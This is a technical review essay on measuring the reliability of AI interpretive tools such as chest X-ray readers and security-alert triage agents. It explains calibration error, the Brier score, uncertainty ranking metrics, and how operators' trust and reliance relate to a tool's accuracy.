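# Calibration, Uncertainty and Operator Trust as Measures of Reliability for AI Interpretive Tools

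## The tool, the operator and the numbers used to judge them

An AI interpretive tool analyses evidence and gives an operator a claim about it, called a reading. The evidence may be a chest X-ray, a record of network traffic or the behaviour of another AI model. A reading might be that a lung has collapsed or that a login belongs to an attacker. The operator, who may be a radiologist, a security analyst or an engineer, decides what to do about the reading.

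Since AI interpretive tools are expected to make some mistakes, a hospital or regulator would like to know in advance whether operators will use them safely, and above all what operators will do when a tool is wrong. Researchers offer several kinds of numbers as a guide, some from the tool alone and some from the people who use it.

### Three tools

The chest-scan reader is the most familiar case. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* describes one called hChestXR, a commercial program in routine use in a Turkish emergency department. The program analyses each X-ray as it arrives in the hospital's image archive. On the same screen, it displays a coloured box around the suspect area and a confidence score from 1 to 100. It looks for eight findings and scores each separately, and according to *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns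 of Artificial Intelligence*, a score above 50 counts as positive. A rival product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, displays a heatmap and a score from 0 to 100 for each finding, which *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* describes as "a probability or abnormality score". Anyone can test a probability of 80 by counting how many patients with that score had the condition, but an abnormality score of 80 may mean only that the image looks more abnormal than one with a score of 70.

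Security-alert classifiers work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for intrusions. Detection rules raise far more alerts than there are attacks, and a first-line analyst has to close each alert or escalate it for deeper investigation. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) study language-model agents that start from a single alert, search the surrounding logs and propose whether to close or escalate the alert. They chose language models partly because these can give their reasons in plain language, which an analyst can inspect and override. A tool's reading and its confidence can come from separate components. In the system of *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026), a language model reasons about whether a detection is a true or a false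 positive, and a calibrator turns that reasoning into a confidence.

The last case is a method that explains another model's output. LIME and SHAP, two widely used examples, estimate how much each input feature contributed to a single prediction. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) leaves room for both in a design for alert screens, where an analyst could see which features of a network connection raised its score. Here the evidence is the model's behaviour, and the reading is a claim about the model, not the network. The feature weights do not give the probability that the explanation is correct. An analyst can also mistakenly accept a false explanation or take a clear one as a sign that the model is right. The paper treats explanations as added context rather than a main signal of trustworthiness, because an interpretable model may still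 not deserve trust.

### From evidence to action

Suppose a thirty-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain and a cough. The evidence is her X-ray, which the software reads as pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) with a stated confidence of 83. The physician can follow the reading and treat the patient for pneumothorax, check it by looking again at the area the software boxed or ordering a CT scan, or override it and look for another cause of the pain. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed radiologists who use chest X-ray tools daily. One said that when the tool flags something she had not seen, she rechecks that spot.

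The same chain applies to a security team, but the options differ in the follow-up they get. Escalating a harmless alert wastes an analyst's time, whereas a closed alert may get no further review, as Tsegai and colleagues point out. If the tool wrongly reads an alert as harmless and the analyst follows that reading, the error can therefore go unnoticed.

Each family of numbers comes from a different place along this chain.

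| Family of numbers | What the evaluator compares | Is an operator needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The tool's readings with the truth | No |
| Calibration | Stated confidence with the share of readings at that confidence that are right | No |
| Uncertainty correlation and discrimination | Stated uncertainty, reading by reading, with where the errors fall | No |
| Trust alignment | The operator's trust or reliance with the tool's reliability | Yes |
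| Decision quality | The actions taken with their consequences, weighted by cost | Yes, or an assumed one |

People often confuse a tool's accuracy, which is measured over many readings, with the confidence it states for a single reading. A tool that is right on 80 scans in 100 but displays 99% confidence on every scan is fairly accurate and badly overconfident. If its maker changes the display to 80% on every scan, the confidence matches the hit rate and the calibration error (the average gap between the two) is zero. The display still doesn't help the physician tell which 20 scans the tool got wrong, so calibration and uncertainty correlation have separate rows.

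Chest-scan and security scores usually run from "surely absent" to "surely present", so a very low score for pneumothorax is a confident reading that there is none, while a middling score is an unconfident reading. Evaluators can also only use the scores that a product releases. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* did not analyse the calibration of hChestXR because the product's scores of 50 or below were unavailable.

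### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation where the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Most of the field uses this definition, and researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Reliance is what the operator does with the reading, and an observer can record it without asking the operator.

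Lee and See separate trust from reliance with a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. An operator may trust an automated system and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, or the effort may outweigh the benefit. People may also rely on a system for reasons other than trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among them. An analyst with four hundred alerts in the queue, for example, may follow a tool she thinks little of.

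Researchers define "trust" in different ways. Some reserve the word for relationships in which a failure would feel like betrayal, and say that people merely rely on objects. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reports this distinction but notes that users often treat machines as if they had intentions. For judging interpretive tools, the useful distinction is between attitude and act, because a questionnaire can capture attitudes, while measuring acts requires a record of behaviour.

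Over-reliance is following a tool's reading when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting a reading that is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. Lee and See give examples of each failure from older automation. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

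Whether reliance is appropriate can only be judged case by case. An operator who accepts every reading from a tool that is right 95 times in 100 will get good results without ever distinguishing a right reading from a wrong one. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe such a person as merely complying with the system. They also point out that agreement alone does not show whether the advice influenced the operator, who might have reached the same view unaided.

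Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It is a disposition rather than an act of over-reliance, so an operator can have a strong automation bias and still not over-rely on a tool on a day when it makes no mistakes. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the human oversight text of the EU's AI Act as consolidated in July 2026, describes automation bias as the possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a high-risk system. It requires providers to supply such systems in a way that lets overseers stay aware of this tendency, interpret the output correctly and, in any particular situation, disregard, override or reverse that output.

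### Properties of the tool and properties of the pair

A hospital can compute a chest-scan tool's calibration from archived X-rays and confirmed diagnoses, without a physician using the tool. That result applies to the tool on that population of patients. The hospital can measure over-reliance only when someone uses the tool, and over-reliance may change with that person's training, the length of the shift and the layout of the screen. Two hospitals with similar patients could install the same software, measure the same calibration and still find that their physicians rely on it quite differently.

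Trust alignment also depends on both the tool and the operator, so measuring it requires data on each. Wischnewski and colleagues included a study in their survey only if it assessed trust, defined or varied the system's ability, and compared the two. Without the last two steps, researchers cannot tell whether a rise in trust is warranted. For example, if physicians trust an AI scan reader more after its maker adds heatmaps, the added trust is desirable only if the tool is reliable.

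Decision quality is harder to assign to either the tool or the operator. An operator's actual decisions depend on both, but an evaluator can also compute the value of decisions from the tool's outputs alone, by assuming someone who always takes the best action given the stated probability. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. Chowdhury and Tanvir assume a less ideal decision-maker. In their simulation of a badly designed alert screen, the "analyst" is a fixed rule that escalates an alert only when the displayed probability reaches 0.7. Both methods are legitimate, but neither observes an operator, so their results are only as good as their assumptions about how people respond to what the screen displays.

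### What it would take for a score to predict behaviour

The practical claim behind all these numbers is that a tool that scores well now will be used safely later. Psychologists who design tests say that a test has predictive validity if its scores forecast what people later do, as when entrance examination marks forecast later grades. For an interpretive tool, the score might be a calibration error or a trust rating, and the outcome is what operators do with the tool's readings.

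A direct test would first score several tools, or several versions of one tool, on the same set of cases, because one tool gives only one calibration error, which is not enough to show a trend. Trust ratings can vary between operators even when they all use the same tool. The researchers would then give operators new cases, record whether they follow, check or override each reading, and test whether better scores go with safer behaviour. Ideally, they would also check whether the scores predict anything that accuracy alone does not.

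Researchers measure over-reliance on the cases where the tool is wrong, and a good tool makes few errors. If a tool errs on 5 readings in 100, an operator who works through 200 cases sees about 10 errors. Researchers can add errors, but then the operators are using a less accurate tool than the one on the market and may learn to doubt it. Studies also have to count the cases where the tool is right, because an operator who overrides every reading never over-relies on the tool but gets no benefit from it.

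Someone must also know the correct answer independently of the tool and the operator. For chest X-rays, a CT scan can provide it, but the pneumothorax study could include only patients who had received a CT as part of their care, and they may not resemble everyone who has an X-ray. The problem is worse for alerts that analysts close without further review, because nobody records the dangerous errors.

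Finally, the score and the behaviour it is meant to predict have to be measured separately. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) observes that researchers often measure trust alignment and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users go along with the AI. If the same count serves as both predictor and outcome, a strong correlation is guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the score predicts behaviour. Similarly, a trust questionnaire given at the end of a session cannot count as a forecast of that session, because the answers may reflect how it went.

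### Four positions

Four views compete over which number deserves the most weight.

- Stated confidence should match how often the tool is right, because an operator can then interpret it directly and use it in a decision, as *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) has it.
- Uncertainty should be highest on the readings that are wrong, because the operator's main need is to know which ones to check.
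- Operators' trust should follow the tool's reliability, so that the trustworthiness they perceive matches the trustworthiness the tool has.
- Only the quality of the resulting decisions counts, so an evaluation should, as Schneider and colleagues argue, reflect the usefulness of those decisions directly.

The first two views disagree about whether the level of a tool's confidence matters or only its order. A tool could display 60 on every right reading and 55 on every wrong one. Its confidence would be far from its hit rate at both values, yet it would separate right from wrong perfectly, and an operator who knew what the two values indicated would never be misled. A defender of calibration will reply that operators do not know this and will take 60 to mean a 60% chance that the reading is right.

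Advocates of trust alignment doubt that any metric measured without an operator can show how operators will behave. They disagree about whether to ask operators about their attitudes or observe what they do. Those who would judge only decisions question whether a score is useful before someone states how much harm each kind of error does. A missed attack usually does far more harm than a false alarm, but accuracy weights the two equally. Schneider and colleagues consider it unclear whether better calibration scores lead to better decisions, and they cite studies on both sides.

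Benk and Sokol argue that matching trust to trustworthiness requires someone who can judge whether the tool's outputs are correct, and that in many real decisions no one can. Calibration and uncertainty correlation also require such a judge. There is usually a correct answer about what a chest X-ray shows, and a CT scan can often establish it. An engineer looking at a SHAP chart seldom has a comparable record of why the model produced its output.

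## The view that stated confidence should match how often the tool is right

The main argument for calibration is that any operator can act on a calibrated number as a probability, whatever their mistakes would cost. Take two physicians who use the same chest-scan tool, which displays a 20% probability of pneumothorax. The first works in a city hospital and considers a missed pneumothorax nine times as harmful as an unnecessary CT scan. The second works in a remote clinic, where a CT means a long ambulance transfer, and considers the two mistakes equally harmful. For either of them, ordering the CT makes sense when

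*p* × (harm of a miss) > (1 − *p*) × (harm of an unnecessary CT),

where *p* is the probability that the patient has a pneumothorax. The first physician should therefore order a CT whenever *p* is above 10%, and the second only when it is above 50%. If one in five patients with this score really has a pneumothorax, the first should order the scan and the second should not. Neither has to test the tool first, and its maker doesn't need to know how either of them weighs the harms.

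*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) proves that no rule using only the displayed number can do better on average than this one. When a calibrated tool displays 20%, the condition is present in 20% of those cases, so the best action for a 20% chance also has the best average result across them. The same reasoning applies to every other value the tool can display. The converse also holds. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) credits Foster and Vohra with the result that a tool is calibrated if and only if nobody who acts on its numbers, in any decision, could have gained by systematically swapping one action for another.

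Operators can also use calibrated confidence to predict how often they will be right if they follow the tool. A physician who follows every reading given with 90% confidence can expect about one in ten to be wrong, and can decide beforehand whether that is acceptable. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, add that people have a natural intuition for probabilities and that other probabilistic models can take calibrated outputs as inputs.

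The proof has two limits. It shows that the result is best on average, not for each patient. If a tool is right for 90% of adults and 70% of children, and is used on equal numbers of each, it can display 80% for everyone and be calibrated, but a physician who knows the patient's age could do better. The proof also assumes that operators have only the number to go on. A radiologist has usually looked at the X-ray too, and because her opinion and the tool's output come from the same image, she cannot combine them as if they were independent evidence.

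### The definition and the expected calibration error

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

P(the reading is right | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* between 0 and 1.

Out of 100 readings at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. If a tool displays the probability of a finding, the finding should be present in a share *p* of the cases with score *p*. This condition is stricter. Suppose a tool gives equal numbers of "present" and "absent" readings at 80% confidence, and 70% of the "present" readings and 90% of the "absent" readings are right. Its confidence is calibrated because 80% of the readings are right overall, but its scores are not, because the finding is present in 70% of the cases scored 80% and in 10% of those scored 20%.

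No real tool meets either condition perfectly, so evaluators measure how far each tool falls short, usually with the expected calibration error (ECE). For example, two tools might read the same 100 scans and each get 80 right. Tool A displays 80% confidence on every scan. Tool B displays 90% on 50 scans and reads all 50 correctly. It displays 70% on the other 50 and reads 30 correctly. An evaluator computes the ECE as follows.

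1. Sort the readings into bins by stated confidence, for example ten bins of equal width. Tool A's readings all land in one bin, and Tool B's in two.
2. In each bin, work out the average stated confidence and the share of readings that are right. Tool A has 80% and 80%. Tool B has 90% and 100% in one bin, and 70% and 60% in the other.
3. Take the size of the gap in each bin, ignoring its sign. Tool A's gap is 0, and both of Tool B's are 0.10.
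4. Average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the readings.

As a formula, with *n* readings in total and *n*ₘ in bin *m*,

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

Tool A's ECE is 0 and Tool B's is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin and suits high-risk uses where the worst bin matters most.

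Tool A has the better ECE, but only Tool B's display helps a physician decide which scans to doubt, because all of its mistakes are among the 50 scans marked 70%. Simeone gives the example of a tool that is also perfectly calibrated, though it ignores the evidence and always reports how common the condition is.

### The Brier score and Murphy's split

Weather forecasters met this problem long before anyone built an AI tool. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way to grade forecasts at the US Weather Bureau that would not tempt forecasters to hedge or to play the system. The score now named after him is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. (Brier's own version summed over both "rain" and "no rain", so it ran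 from 0 to 2 and gave twice the modern value.)

Its main virtue is that honesty pays. If the true chance of an event is *q* and a forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when *p* = *q*. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules. Brier wrote that a forecaster who forecast only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would soon find he was "fooling nobody but himself".

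In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way of splitting the score into three parts, which follows from the same equation. Group the forecasts by stated probability and let *q* be the observed rate in each group. Averaging (*p* − *q*)² over the groups gives the first part, which Murphy called reliability. It is a penalty for miscalibration, so a low value is good. Averaging *q*(1 − *q*) gives the rest, and that equals the overall variability of the outcomes minus the variance of *q* across groups. So

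Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the overall rate, and it depends on the cases alone. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's rate and the overall rate. It rewards a forecaster for sorting cases into groups that turn out differently. For the two chest-scan tools, with "the reading is right" as the event, the sums come out like this:

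| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80% on all 100 scans | 90% on 50 scans, 70% on 50 |
| Share right | 80% | 100% and 60% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 |
| Reliability (penalty) | 0 | 0.01 |
| Resolution (credit) | 0 | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Tool B has the better Brier score because its credit for resolution is four times its penalty for miscalibration. Brier had already observed that good agreement between forecast and observed frequencies does not by itself show that forecasts are useful, because their usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster uses the extreme categories. Brier's paper includes a calibration table of the kind evaluators still draw up, based on 85 rain forecasts. It rained more often when the forecasters gave rain a higher chance, but only about half the time when they put the chance at 80% or more.

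A defender of calibration can accept all this and recommend correcting the confidence levels Tool B displays. If it displayed 100% and 60%, its ECE on these scans would be 0 and its Brier score would be 0.12, the best of any version. But 50 scans are too few to justify displaying 100%, because a tool that is wrong on 6% of such scans would still get 50 in a row right about one time in twenty.

### From forecasters to neural networks

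Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, trace the formal notion of calibration to the statistician Philip Dawid's 1982 work. Its prominence in machine learning owes much to Guo and colleagues, who found in 2017 that current neural networks were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but much worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for an old five-layer design. Their explanation was that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident.

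They also found that a simple fix, temperature scaling, cut the large network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. The method divides the network's raw scores by a single constant before converting them to probabilities, and the engineer picks the constant that best fits a set of held-out cases. The top-scoring category stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

The finding does not hold in general. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 image models from 16 families and found that several of the most accurate recent families were also among the best calibrated. A tool's calibration therefore has to be measured, because its age and accuracy are poor guides to it.

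### Why small samples mislead

Measuring calibration is harder than the two-tool example suggests. An evaluator might test a perfectly calibrated tool on 200 cases, sorted by confidence into ten bins of 20. If the tool's stated confidence ranges only from 79.5% to 80.5%, its true accuracy is about 80% throughout. Each bin should then contain about 16 right readings, but by chance many will contain 14 or 18. The ECE ignores the sign of each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy, so these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. The standard deviation of a bin's hit rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 0.09, and the average gap is about four-fifths of that. The evaluator should expect an ECE near 0.07, even though the tool's true ECE is 0. With 2,000 cases, the figure falls to about 0.02.

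This error is also smaller for more accurate tools. A perfectly calibrated tool that is right 95% of the time would have an expected ECE of about 0.04 on the same 200 cases, because hit rates near 100% vary less. A buyer comparing the two tools would conclude that the more accurate one was better calibrated, even though both were perfectly calibrated.

Wide bins cause the opposite error. If the evaluator of Tool B uses only two bins, below and above 50%, all 100 readings fall into the upper one. Their average confidence is 80% and 80% of them are right, so the ECE is 0 because overconfidence on half of the scans cancels out underconfidence on the other half. Minderer and colleagues explain that wide bins always bias the estimate downwards and small samples always bias it upwards, so the net error can go either way. In a set of related image models, they found that calibration error after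 temperature scaling varied almost linearly with classification error, but the number of bins determined whether the more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated.

According to Bairaktari and colleagues, the best compromise for binned ECE is to increase the number of bins with roughly the cube root of the number of cases. If one ignores constant factors, this would suggest about 6 bins for 200 cases and 13 for 2,000. The estimation error then shrinks with the cube root as well, so halving it takes eight times as many cases. A public benchmark of photographs can supply that many, but a hospital that needs a CT scan to confirm each answer would find it much harder.

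ECE has another fault that more data cannot fix. It is discontinuous, which means that two tools an operator could not tell apart can get very different scores. Suppose Tool A's maker changes its display by a tenth of a percentage point, so that it reads 80.1% on the 80 scans it gets right and 79.9% on the 20 it gets wrong. No physician would notice, but the exact ECE jumps from 0 to 0.32 because the readings marked 80.1% are now always right and those marked 79.9% are always wrong. The binned ECE also jumps if a boundary lies at 80%, but it stays close to 0 if one bin runs from 75% to 85%.

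Researchers have proposed several fixes. Debiased estimators subtract from the squared gap in each bin the part that chance alone would produce. In the example of 20 cases per bin, that part is 0.16 / 20, or 0.008. Subtracting it removes the upward bias but doesn't reveal gaps hidden inside a wide bin. Simeone recommends dropping the bins. An evaluator can instead sort the cases by stated probability, plot the running total of the differences between predicted and observed outcomes, and compute a p-value for the hypothesis that the tool is perfectly calibrated.

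Smooth measures avoid the jumps. The smooth calibration error is the largest total obtainable by multiplying each reading's error by a weight, where readings with nearly equal confidence must have nearly equal weights. This constraint prevents 79.9% and 80.1% from being treated as unrelated values. Another measure, smooth ECE, adds a little random noise to the stated confidences instead of sorting them into bins. Bairaktari and colleagues report that its estimation error shrinks at the same cube-root rate.

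Any of these measures is hard to interpret without a margin of error. If 16 of the 20 readings in a bin are right, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from about 58% to 92%. Resampling the test cases gives a poor interval for the ECE, because each resample adds chance variation, which tends to raise the ECE since it cannot go below zero. A more informative check is to keep the tool's stated confidences, simulate outcomes as if they were accurate, and see how large an ECE arises by chance. With 200 readings in ten bins, about one perfectly calibrated tool in twenty would score 0.10 or worse, so a measured ECE of 0.10, the same as Tool B's, would be only weak evidence of miscalibration.

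### Measuring the cost of miscalibration

Even an exact ECE may be a poor measure of harm. Hu and Wu describe a weather forecast that gives a 40% chance of rain on half the days and 60% on the other half. It rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, so the ECE is 0.20. A person who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing, because the forecast and the true chance are always on the same side of 50%. Someone who takes an umbrella at any chance above 30% does lose, because they carry it on days when the true chance is only 20%.

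Hu and Wu therefore propose the calibration decision loss. For a given decision, they measure how much better a person who trusts the stated confidences would do if each were first corrected to the true frequency. The calibration decision loss is the largest such gain over all possible decisions, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. When it is low, no operator would gain much from the correction, even one whose payoffs the evaluator doesn't know. Hu and Wu prove that the loss always lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE, so an ECE of 0.10 could mean a worst-case loss anywhere from 0.01 to 0.20.

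For Tool B, the loss falls only on operators whose thresholds lie between a displayed confidence and the actual rate at which those readings are right. A physician who follows any reading that is more than 65% likely to be right would follow the readings marked 70%, although only 60% of them are right. A physician with a threshold of 80% would lose nothing by believing the display. Tool A has a calibration decision loss of exactly 0, however uninformative its readings are, because the measure counts only the harm of believing a wrong number.

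Nobody can estimate the calibration decision loss from a finite sample. Bairaktari and colleagues show this with a perfectly calibrated tool whose probabilities are spread evenly between one-third and two-thirds. In any sample, each stated probability occurs only once, and the event either happened in that case or did not, so the observed frequency is 0% or 100%. Replacing the stated probabilities with these frequencies would seem to improve decisions greatly. For one simple decision, the apparent loss is at least 1/9 however many cases the evaluator collects, although the real loss is 0. They conclude that no measure can both cap the losses of everyone who takes the exact stated probability at face value and shrink to zero on samples from a calibrated tool.

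Earlier researchers avoided this problem by weakening the guarantee. The cutoff calibration error, for example, protects operators only against errors that a steadily rising correction of the scores would fix. Bairaktari and colleagues keep the full guarantee but have the operator round the stated confidence to a coarse grid before acting. On a grid of sixteenths, a stated 83% lies between 81.25% and 87.5%, and the operator rounds up with a probability of 28% and down otherwise, so that the average stays at 83%. Many readings now share each value, which makes their hit rate meaningful.

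Their measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss, rounds the test data in the same way. For each possible threshold, it counts only the grid values whose true hit rates lie on the other side of the threshold, ignoring discrepancies small enough to come from rounding. It then takes the result for the worst threshold. It needs less data than ECE because chance variation in a group of readings near 30% will hardly ever push their hit rate past a threshold of 80%, so most of the noise doesn't affect the score. The grid also adjusts automatically, becoming coarser when the tool is badly calibrated. The estimation error shrinks almost with the square root of the number of cases, and Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure with the same guarantee can do much better. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many cases instead of eight.

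There is still little evidence that the new score helps in practice. In simulations with 1,000 cases, it varied less from sample to sample than binned ECE in all four settings, and less than the smooth and cutoff measures in three of them. A second test compared each score with the actual losses in one particular decision, made by simulated users who did not round. With inverted predictions, the cutoff measure no longer correlated with the losses and the new score still correlated moderately, but plain binned ECE still correlated strongly. The guarantee is also loose. It caps the operator's loss at four times the score, so a score of 0.08 guarantees only a loss of at most 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

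Asking a physician to round numbers at random may seem unrealistic. Bairaktari and colleagues note that always rounding down preserves the guarantee and the sample size but brings back sudden jumps in the score. A tool's maker could then build the rounding into the tool, so that it displays only a few fixed values.

### Is calibration necessary or sufficient?

In *U-Trustworthy Models* (AAAI 2024), Vashistha and Farahi argue that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for trustworthiness. They call a model trustworthy for a class of decisions if no other model could achieve a higher expected payoff in any of them. For decisions where the user acts if the score is above some threshold, they prove that any model that ranks cases in the order of their true probabilities is trustworthy, even if every probability it gives is wrong.

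They illustrate both halves of the claim with 400 simulated data sets. A calibrated but deliberately uninformative model did worse than the ideal model, while a miscalibrated model with the right ranking matched it. They then compared models that predict who owns a home, using the 2019 American Housing Survey. Logistic regression had the better Brier score, 0.177 against 0.182, but a random forest ranked households better and achieved a slightly higher payoff, 0.744 against 0.739. They recommend judging models by a ranking score, the area under the ROC curve. The margin in the housing data is about the size of the reported uncertainty, so most of the support for the claim comes from the theorem.

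Minderer and colleagues offer a different kind of support. They compared pairs of image models in which one was more accurate and the other better calibrated, and assumed that a user could set aside low-confidence cases for a fixed penalty. The more accurate model led to a lower total penalty unless the user set aside more than about 70% of cases.

The objection is right that calibration alone is not sufficient, and Tool A proves it. Few defenders of calibration need to deny this, since Brier made the same point in 1950 and Murphy's decomposition gives resolution its own term. The comparison by Minderer and colleagues also weakens the view only slightly, because temperature scaling can improve calibration without changing accuracy, so a buyer seldom has to choose between them.

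The best reply to the argument that calibration is unnecessary is that the threshold is harder to set without it. Vashistha and Farahi choose each model's threshold by trying different values and keeping the one that gives the best results. This requires cases with known answers, and someone must repeat the search whenever the weight given to each kind of error changes. Vashistha and Farahi also derive a formula, much like the one for the two physicians, that gives the threshold from those weights alone, but it applies to the ideal model, whose scores are true probabilities. If a tool ranks cases well but is miscalibrated, a physician who starts to worry more about missed cases knows that her threshold should fall but not how far. To find out, she would have to learn what probabilities the tool's scores correspond to, which is a form of calibration.

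Vashistha and Farahi exclude problems that require an unbiased estimate of risk, and they acknowledge that their standard is hard to test because nobody knows how well the ideal model would rank the cases. Their argument is strongest for a security team that keeps one tool, weighs errors consistently and has a large archive of investigated alerts, since such a team can tune its threshold directly. It is weakest for a tool sold to hundreds of hospitals, where physicians weigh the harms differently and few will ever have enough confirmed cases to set their own threshold.

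## The view that uncertainty should single out the errors

An operator who doesn't have time to check every reading needs to know which ones to check. Suppose a physician can recheck 50 of the 100 readings from each of the two chest-scan tools. With Tool B, she checks the 50 marked 70% and catches all 20 errors. With Tool A, despite its perfect calibration, she has to pick 50 at random, so on average she catches 10 of its 20 errors and acts on the other 10.

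Correcting Tool B's confidence levels would not help her, because the scans would stay in the same order and she would check the same 50. Advocates of this view argue that for someone in her position, all that matters is how well the tool sorts its readings, which Murphy's resolution term also rewards.

The argument assumes that somebody is available to check. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, separate two uses of uncertainty on this basis. Software that outlines structures in medical images can handle the common, easy areas and refer the unusual ones to a radiologist, so it only has to distinguish its correct predictions from its errors. A self-driving car often can't wait for human help, so its planning software needs a probability it can act on at once.

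### Separating right readings from wrong ones

The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right reading has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Tool B's wrong readings are all at 70%. Of its 80 right readings, 50 are higher, at 90%, and 30 tie at 70%. Its AUROC is therefore 50/80 + ½ × 30/80, or 0.81. With Tool A every pair ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

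An evaluator can also correlate uncertainty with error directly, scoring each reading 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. For Tool B the correlation is 0.5. This is the highest possible value for a tool that makes 20 errors and splits its readings evenly between two confidence levels, because all 20 errors are already in the uncertain half. Tool A's correlation is undefined because its uncertainty never varies.

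The AUROC does not measure how many errors a tool makes. If Tool B also misread the other 30 scans marked 70%, its AUROC would rise from 0.81 to a perfect 1, although it would be wrong half the time. Ding and colleagues produced the same effect with a real network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, by counting some of its least certain right answers as wrong. When they did this to 300 of the 10,000 answers, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.3% and the AUROC rose from 93.7% to 98.1%. A developer judged by AUROC alone could therefore improve the score by making the tool less accurate. Comparing AUROCs is fair only between ways of stating uncertainty about the same set of readings.

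### When errors differ in size

Some tools give measurements, which can be wrong by a little or a lot. Suppose a tool measures the width of the air gap in a pneumothorax on five scans and gives an uncertainty for each measurement.

| Scan | Stated uncertainty (mm) | Actual error (mm) | Uncertainty rank | Error rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
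| 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the last two columns. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) describes it as a standard metric for how well uncertainty ranks errors. If no values tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between the two ranks of a scan and *n* is the number of scans. Here the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means that the two orders agree completely, 0 means that there is no consistent relation, and −1 means that the tool is surest where it is most wrong.

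Because ρ depends only on ranks, the tool's maker could divide every stated uncertainty by ten without changing it. Scan 4 would then have a stated uncertainty of 0.4 mm and an error of 7 mm. *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (2023) warns that a method which always states low uncertainty can still score well. Its remedy is a second metric, an AUROC that counts every error above a chosen size as a failure. The AUROC focuses on the errors large enough to matter, but it also depends only on order, so it doesn't solve the problem of scale.

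Sparsification error takes the size of every error into account. The evaluator removes the scans one at a time, most uncertain first, and records the average error of those that remain. The evaluator then repeats this in the ideal order, largest error first. In the example, removing scan 5 leaves an average error of 2.63 mm, whereas the ideal order removes scan 4 and leaves 2.13 mm. The area under the sparsification error (AUSE) is the average gap between the two curves, which is 0.2 mm here. Dividing by the average error over all five scans, 3.1 mm, gives 0.065. Zero is ideal, but there is no fixed upper limit, so an evaluator can use AUSE to tell which of two tools ranks its errors better, but not whether either ranks them well.

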